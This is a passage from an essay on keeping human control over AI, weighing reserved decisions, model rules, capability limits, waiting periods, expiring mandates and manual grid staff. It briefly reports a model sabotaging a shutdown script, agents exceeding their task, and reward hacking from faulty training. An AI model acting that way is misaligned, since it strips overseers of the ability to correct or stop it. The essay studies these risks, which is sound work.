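- They can revoke its authority in practice as well as in law.

An arrangement can pass some of these tests and fail others. A town with an off switch but no way to judge results won't know when to use the switch. Skilled engineers may know exactly what is wrong, but a 20-year contract can still prevent the town from fixing it. The tests also cover only what people are able to do, so a council could pass all four and still approve everything without scrutiny.

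### Decisions reserved for people

The simplest arrangement is a list of decisions that AI systems may not make. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment passes the first and third tests, since a leader needs no machine to decide against a launch. It does much less to meet the second, because an AI system could still read the satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and rank the possible replies, and a president might have only minutes to choose.

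In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had picked up nothing. Petrov could doubt the system because he had knowledge and instruments that didn't depend on it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is meant to give ordinary officials the same ability. It covers "high-risk" systems, which can include safety components of electricity supply and software that ranks emergency patients, so parts of the town's system might qualify. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must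 generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person misses one false match in five, two independent checks will together miss one in 25, but they will still miss one in five if the second person always trusts the first.

The article is strong on the second test and part of the fourth, but weak on the third. It calls for a stop button that halts the system in a safe state. A face-recognition system can simply halt, but if the town's grid controller halts and nobody can take over, the town loses power.

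A decision reserved for a person becomes a formality when she would give the same answer whether the system's recommendation was good or bad. This usually happens because she has too little time, sees only what the system shows her, or would face serious consequences for refusing. Suppose an official must confirm 120 recommendations in a six-hour shift, which allows three minutes each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can check only 24 of them, and her signature on the other 96 is little more than a formality.

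Planted mistakes can show more reliably than the override rate whether officials are still making the decisions. Airports already project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to see whether staff notice them. A town could similarly add 20 bad recommendations to the clinic's queue each month, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. If officials caught only two, the council would know that the officials were no longer really making the decisions.

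### Rules written into the models

AI companies also write rules for the models themselves. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that gives very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, above even Claude's broader ethical judgement. Claude may refuse a task and object openly, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives and to avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. It calls for extreme caution about granting AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power, which it treats as a much bigger step than letting them do more on their own.

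The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers and users. Under it, models should stay within an agreed scope when they work alone, and must not pursue aims of their own such as evading shutdown or gathering resources. They should also help users reach their own conclusions without steering them towards a hidden agenda.

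If models followed these rules, both documents would help a lot with the fourth test, because people can revoke the authority of a system that accepts shutdown. They would help less with the first, because the companies write the rules and can change them, so a town that relies on Claude to behave well also relies on Anthropic to do so. The rules also can't give the town's engineers the skills to run the grid.

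Written rules are evidence of what a company wants, but behaviour has to be tested separately. In a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. That model is now old, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also went far outside their assigned task. The best comparison for user autonomy is still Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark, but its scores cover models released before the constitution, so they can't show whether the constitution works.

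Fairly ordinary flaws in training explain the gap between a model's written rules and its behaviour. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. If a task is badly designed, the model can earn rewards for breaking the rules. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

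### Limits on capability

Even a perfectly aligned AI system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made this argument on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where that limit should be, who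 would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The education researcher Stephen Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). His criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because it gives no number for the limit, so nobody can break it. But he is too harsh on the idea, since a limit that moves with the evidence can still bind. On the first test, OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name a body that could make the decision.

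The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 on average, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the pretraining loss, which here is ln 8, or about 2.08. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements.

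Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. First, it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The OpenAI models he used as examples show how much that can be:

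| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks companies could avoid the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

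Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures fit the second test better because they bear directly on whether people can still follow what is happening. The data scientist Ben Lorica similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

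Outsiders also need access to the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's agents. Anthropic also let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up its research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of its conclusion.

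### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

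The wait gives people time to examine a model before anything depends on it, which helps with the second test. It also helps with the fourth, because a model is easier to hold back when nobody relies on it yet. The wait probably wouldn't slow progress much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

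The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days grossly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems, so the waits would total only 84 days. The forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but on either calculation the waits are much more useful for inspection than for delay.

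Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that the industry should regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei asks for legislation, so their positions are closer than Karpf's title suggests. But until a law passes, Anthropic decides how long it waits and can shorten that wait, so the arrangement fails the first test for everyone outside the company.

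### Tracking influence and letting mandates expire

Limits on AI do nothing to keep people capable. Chin and colleagues start with people instead, and organise their recommendations around their four aspects of control for individuals, organised groups and humanity. In the town, the council would need to be able to reset its goals, have its own sources of information, keep enough people and equipment to respond when things go wrong, and make sure its suppliers aren't working against it.

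Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, restricting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. Their suggestions include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to support people's incomes. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The tax would keep residents fed and housed, but it would also make the government depend more on data centres than on residents, who couldn't easily protect the payment from cuts. Limits on ownership would help stop AI systems from building up power of their own, but wouldn't stop a few people from doing the same.

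Tracking its influence over the system would give the council some warning if that influence declined. The council could publish how many planted mistakes its officials caught, how many of its amendments changed what the system did, and when staff last ran the grid by hand. Officials would learn to look good on any fixed set of measures, so the tests should vary and outsiders should run some of them.

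An expiring mandate goes further, and is a good defence against passive loss of control, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. Under a five-year mandate, the system's authority ends unless the council votes to renew it, whereas an ordinary delegation leaves the system in charge until the council votes to remove it.

Renewals can also become a formality. Britain's Parliament has to renew the law behind its armed forces at least every five years, and it always does, because nobody wants to risk letting the law lapse. But in the United States, Congress let a surveillance power known as Section 215 expire in 2020, and the government carried on with its other powers. An expiry date gives people a real choice only if they can manage without the thing that expires. The town's staff should therefore run the grid by hand in the fourth year of the mandate, while there is still time to fix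 any problems before the vote.

### The price of running the grid by hand

In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because they still knew how and the equipment still allowed it.

Suppose that running the town's grid without AI takes two engineers at every hour of the year. That is 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 hours of work. If each engineer works 1,600 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, the town needs 11 of them. With illustrative prices, the yearly bill looks like this:

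| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 11 engineers at $90,000 each | $990,000 |
| Four days a year of running the grid by hand | $160,000 |
| Simulator, manual switches and spare parts | $150,000 |
| Total | $1,300,000 |

Shared among 6,500 households, this comes to $200 each. The council's accountant compares the total with the cost of a disaster. If the AI system has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly each year, and a long blackout would cost the town $40 million, the staff save an average of 0.02 × $40 million = $800,000 a year. This is less than they cost, so on this calculation the town should dismiss them.

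The accountant has left out the staff's value to the town when nothing fails. Suppose the town pays its AI supplier $5 million a year. A supplier that knows the town can't leave might charge 15 per cent more, or $750,000. Adding this saving brings the staff's value to $1.55 million, more than they cost. The staff also keep the council's vote meaningful, a benefit with no obvious price.

The pressure to cut them would still be strong. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, there is an 82 per cent chance of ten years without a serious failure, so a councillor could easily serve for a decade and never see the engineers needed. The first cut does no visible harm, because ten engineers can cover the shifts with some overtime. Once only seven are left, they can keep two people on duty for only about 15 hours a day. They still cost $630,000 but can no longer do the job, so the next council has a much better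 argument for dismissing them than the first had.

Fewer new engineers may enter the field as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it replaces them. A student who expects grid work to disappear will train for something else.

Some savings are sensible. The engineers could spend quiet shifts on maintenance, or the town could plan to supply only the clinics, water pumps and a few shelters by hand, which might take half as many people. Five towns could also share one team for $260,000 each. That works if their systems fail at different times, but if all five use the same AI system, one faulty update could leave them all needing the team on the same night.

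### Many AI systems in place of one

The risk of sharing a supplier seems to favour having many competing AI systems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* presents a future with widely distributed power as the safer one. Dean Ball makes a more qualified case in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He wants a balance in which no small group can dominate the rest, and thinks written guarantees alone won't secure it. He doesn't want maximum decentralisation, because it could let any malicious person harm thousands of others. He would also require that high-stakes AI actions affecting other people's safety or property be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

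Competition helps with the second and fourth tests. The town can use one company's system to check a budget drafted by another's, and it can drop a supplier without going back to manual work. This depends on the systems having different faults and on the town being able to move its records between them. Ball's traceability rule would help too, since residents can't challenge a decision if nobody answers for it.

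But the town could dismiss any one of these systems and still need at least one of the others. Having many systems doesn't ensure that people set the goals, either. If every supplier's system recommends the cheapest plan because suppliers compete on price, the council gets several versions of the same advice. So competition is useful alongside trained staff and expiring mandates, but it is a poor replacement for them.

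### Rivals who delegate more

All of these arrangements require money or time, and rivals who do without them may win, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. This pressure already seems to have affected Amodei's waiting period. He recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 for Anthropic alone. Reuters linked the difference to commercial pressure in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

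Suppose two towns compete for a factory worth $3 million a year to whichever gets it. The factory goes where electricity is cheaper, and if prices are equal, each town has an even chance. Keeping grid staff is worth $250,000 a year to a town after costs, as in the example above, but it makes electricity dearer. The table shows what the first town can expect each year:

| | Second town keeps its staff | Second town cuts its staff |
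|---|---|---|
| First town keeps its staff | $1.75 million | $0.25 million |
| First town cuts its staff | $3 million | $1.5 million |

The first town gains by cutting staff whether or not the second does. The second town faces the same choice, so both cut, even if neither council is careless or greedy. Each ends up with $1.5 million, but would have had $1.75 million if both had kept their staff.

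The objection is therefore correct about what a town can do alone, but it supports joint rules more than giving up. If a regional law required every town to keep enough staff, neither town would lose the factory by complying. Electricity already works partly like this. After a 2003 blackout affected some 50 million people, the United States made reliability standards mandatory. These standards require grid operators to use certified staff and to practise restoring power. OpenAI makes the same argument for its capability limits. It says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules.

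Joint rules are much harder between countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a shared limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", and calls for joint rules with no way to enforce them could be criticised on the same grounds.

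Some of these rules would be much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can test in a day whether a town could manage without its AI system by asking the staff to run the grid without it. Checking a company's pretraining loss would require access to its models and test data, and the company might have deliberately made the number look worse. A secret project in another country would be even harder to inspect. Governments could start with fallback staff and expiring mandates for essential services, which they can require at home without a treaty. Those rules would not stop a foreign rival from building a superintelligence, so limits on the most capable models would still need an agreement that each side can check.
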